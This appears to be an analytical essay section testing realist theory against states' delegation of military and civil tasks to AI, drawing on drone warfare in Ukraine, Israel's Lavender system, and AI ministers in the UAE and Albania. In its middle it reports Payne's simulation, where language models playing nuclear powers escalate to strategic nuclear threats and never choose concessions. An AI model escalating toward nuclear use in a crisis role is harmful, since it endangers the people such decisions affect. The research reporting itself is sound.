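Information about accuracy also has a large effect on support for autonomous weapons. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, researchers asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-backed operation against insurgents. Many switched to the autonomous drone when told that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong people. This change did not depend on a rival building such weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes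 a later experiment that some of the same researchers ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was highest in China.

None of these studies shows that a shift in voters' opinions would change a government's policy. Morning Consult (2026) asked 1,976 Americans about military AI on 25 February 2026, the day before Anthropic refused the new term. Only 21 per cent wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted to research them without deploying them. Respondents thought, by 47 to 29 per cent, that penalising Anthropic would be government overreach, but Hegseth went ahead with the penalty six days later.

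### Whether the most endangered states delegate most

Ukraine fits the third prediction best. Russia has been trying to conquer it since 2022, Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and jamming cuts many of its drones off from their pilots. Its engineers responded with small computers that recognise a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone through the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones on average for each hit, instead of nearly seven.

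In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several airfields. It said that people flew the drones, and that software took over along a planned route if a drone lost its signal. Ukraine gave the software this narrow task to cope with jamming, and would have needed to do so even if every Russian drone had a human pilot.

But Russia seems to have gone at least as far. In the same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, although the Ukrainians had wreckage to examine. If the danger a state faces determined how much it delegates to AI, Ukraine should be well ahead, because Russia has the larger army and about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and nobody was trying to conquer it.

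A realist could reply that Russian soldiers in the field are in danger, and that the prediction should apply to battles rather than whole countries. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim much narrower. A commander whose drones are being jammed has strong reasons to let them finish an attack alone, but a ministry at peace doesn't have those reasons just because its country has a rival.

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is harder to explain by rivalry. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to its sources, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied that the software identified terrorists and said that analysts had to check each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, officers kept the formal power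 to decide but delegated much of the judgment to the software. Hamas had murdered some 1,200 people in Israel, so Israel's fear was real, but Hamas had no comparable AI for Israel to match. The magazine's sources described a demand for more targets than analysts could find.

The United States is the largest exception. Two oceans, weak neighbours and a nuclear arsenal make it as secure as any great power, yet no government has announced a broader programme of military AI. The United States also has the leading companies and the most money. North Korea fears for its survival and has tested attack drones that its state media say use AI, but it can't easily buy the best chips. Much of the variation between states may therefore come from what they can afford and build, as Horowitz found with earlier military innovations. Isolating the effect of fear would require comparing states that have similar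 technology but face different degrees of danger, and few such pairs exist.

### Whether similar states converge

Waltz expected states in close military competition to imitate each other's successes and become alike, and the war between Russia and Ukraine offers the best evidence that they do. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones widely, in 2024, and Ukraine was making its own in large numbers within about a year. Both sides have added image recognition to cheap attack drones, and each studies the weapons it shoots down.

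Some of the similarity comes from a shared supplier. Ukrainian investigators found an American Nvidia computer, a type sold for robots and cameras, inside the V2U. If everyone can buy the same small computer, engineers with the same jamming problem will tend to find the same solution, even without seeing each other's work. Railways may have enlarged all of Europe's armies in a similar way.

Away from the front line, states in similar positions have made different choices. Britain, France and the United States are nuclear-armed democracies in the same alliance with the same main adversaries. Britain and France endorsed the declaration on military AI at A Coruña, but the United States declined. The declaration is not binding, so this doesn't prove that their weapons will differ. But a theory in which danger and power determine policy doesn't explain the split.

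No two states face exactly the same danger, so it is hard to know whether they would act alike if they did. A simulation can put different players in an identical situation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. One power had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took more risks. In each turn, a model first described the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it would do and chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

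Payne used seven scenarios. In one of them, a power that backed down risked losing its allies' trust. The results depended heavily on which models played:

| Players in the alliance scenario | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850, the threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575, above the first use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 |
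| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125, nuclear signalling without use | 40 |

On this scale, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The starting position was the same in all three games, so Payne concludes that the character of the players mattered more than the structure. Waltz's critics would expect this result. Among real states, a hidden difference in geography or weapons could explain it, but that objection doesn't apply to these games.

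A realist can find support in the same games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. It had more nuclear weapons than its opponents but showed that it wouldn't use them, so they kept advancing. Payne reads this as confirming Mearsheimer's warning that others exploit restraint. Waltz could add that he claimed only that a state may suffer for holding back, not that structure prevents it from doing so.

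However, the simulation's rules helped produce that penalty. The players competed for territory, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Payne's simulated leaders couldn't trade, sign an arms agreement with inspections, or get richer together during ten years of peace. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without nuclear war, while one side slowly lost ground. That side lost under the scoring rules, but most governments would prefer this outcome to what happened in the other two games.

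When the scenario included a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight, and its typical highest level rose from 175 to 900. Payne attributes most of the change to the deadline but accepts that he can't be sure, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The results do suggest that a player can look restrained for a long time and then act very differently when it is about to lose. Governments face the same problem when they judge a rival by its peaceful record.

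These models' behaviour is weak evidence of how states would behave. Each pair of models played each scenario at most once, so chance could explain part of any difference. The models learned from human writing that includes Waltz, Mearsheimer and Cold War plans for nuclear war, so when their reasoning resembles realism, they may be reproducing those texts. Unlike national leaders, they had no parliaments, budgets or families to consider. In 21 games they never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, whereas in 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

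The games also simulate crises rather than the choice of whether to delegate, so they are better evidence of what might happen if governments did delegate. Two states facing the same danger could act differently because one had bought its software from OpenAI and the other from Google. Delegation would then make a state's behaviour harder to predict from its position, and a government trying to judge its rival would need to know which model and version the rival used.

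### Civil government

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved an office to use AI in drafting and revising laws. Its AI system is meant to link existing laws with court rulings and data on public services, and to suggest changes. The government said the system could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, promised it would also be more precise. In June he announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

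His stated reasons were speed and quality. The Emirates compete with Saudi Arabia and Singapore for investors, and a country that can change its company law in a month may attract some of them. This kind of rivalry also exists between American states, which live under one government. Prestige matters as well, since Emirati announcements tend to stress being first in the world. Officially, the system only advises, and ministers still approve the laws. How much they delegate in practice will depend on whether anyone reads the drafts closely, and a faster process leaves less time to do so.

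In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a program that had previously helped people find documents on a government website. He said it would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is among the main obstacles. No rival had an AI minister, and Albania has belonged to NATO since 2009, so military competition explains almost nothing about the appointment.

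The title also exaggerated the delegation, because the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. In December prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Software that scores bids doesn't stop the people who write its rules and enter its data from taking bribes. Diella has more in common with the supersonic jets that some governments buy to look modern than with the general staffs that governments have copied after losing a war.

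American civil agencies are a better test of whether rivalry explains government use of AI, because their government constantly describes AI as a race. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to adopt AI faster, but it also required safeguards, including human oversight, for uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety. If competition with China forced governments to loosen limits everywhere, one would expect these safeguards to be among the first to go, because a day's delay at a benefits office would not matter to a foreign enemy.

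Governments adopt particular AI programmes mostly for domestic reasons. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. The trial is meant to cut waste, and the companies earn a share of the savings. A clinician has to confirm each refusal, so the decision formally stays with a person, but the company that employs the clinician gains from refusals. In the same month the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules needed only to be good enough, and that he wanted many more of them much sooner. He was trying to carry out the president's agenda before the end of the term.

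In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. These prices don't cover the cost of serving thousands of officials, but they make sense if a company expects staff who learn to use its model to keep using it after the price rises. Because trying the product costs almost nothing, an agency may accept without thinking carefully about rivalry with China or its own needs.

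Anthropic's offer ended after the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A tax official who used Claude to summarise letters lost access to it because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance, although neither China's AI nor the quality of the summaries had changed.
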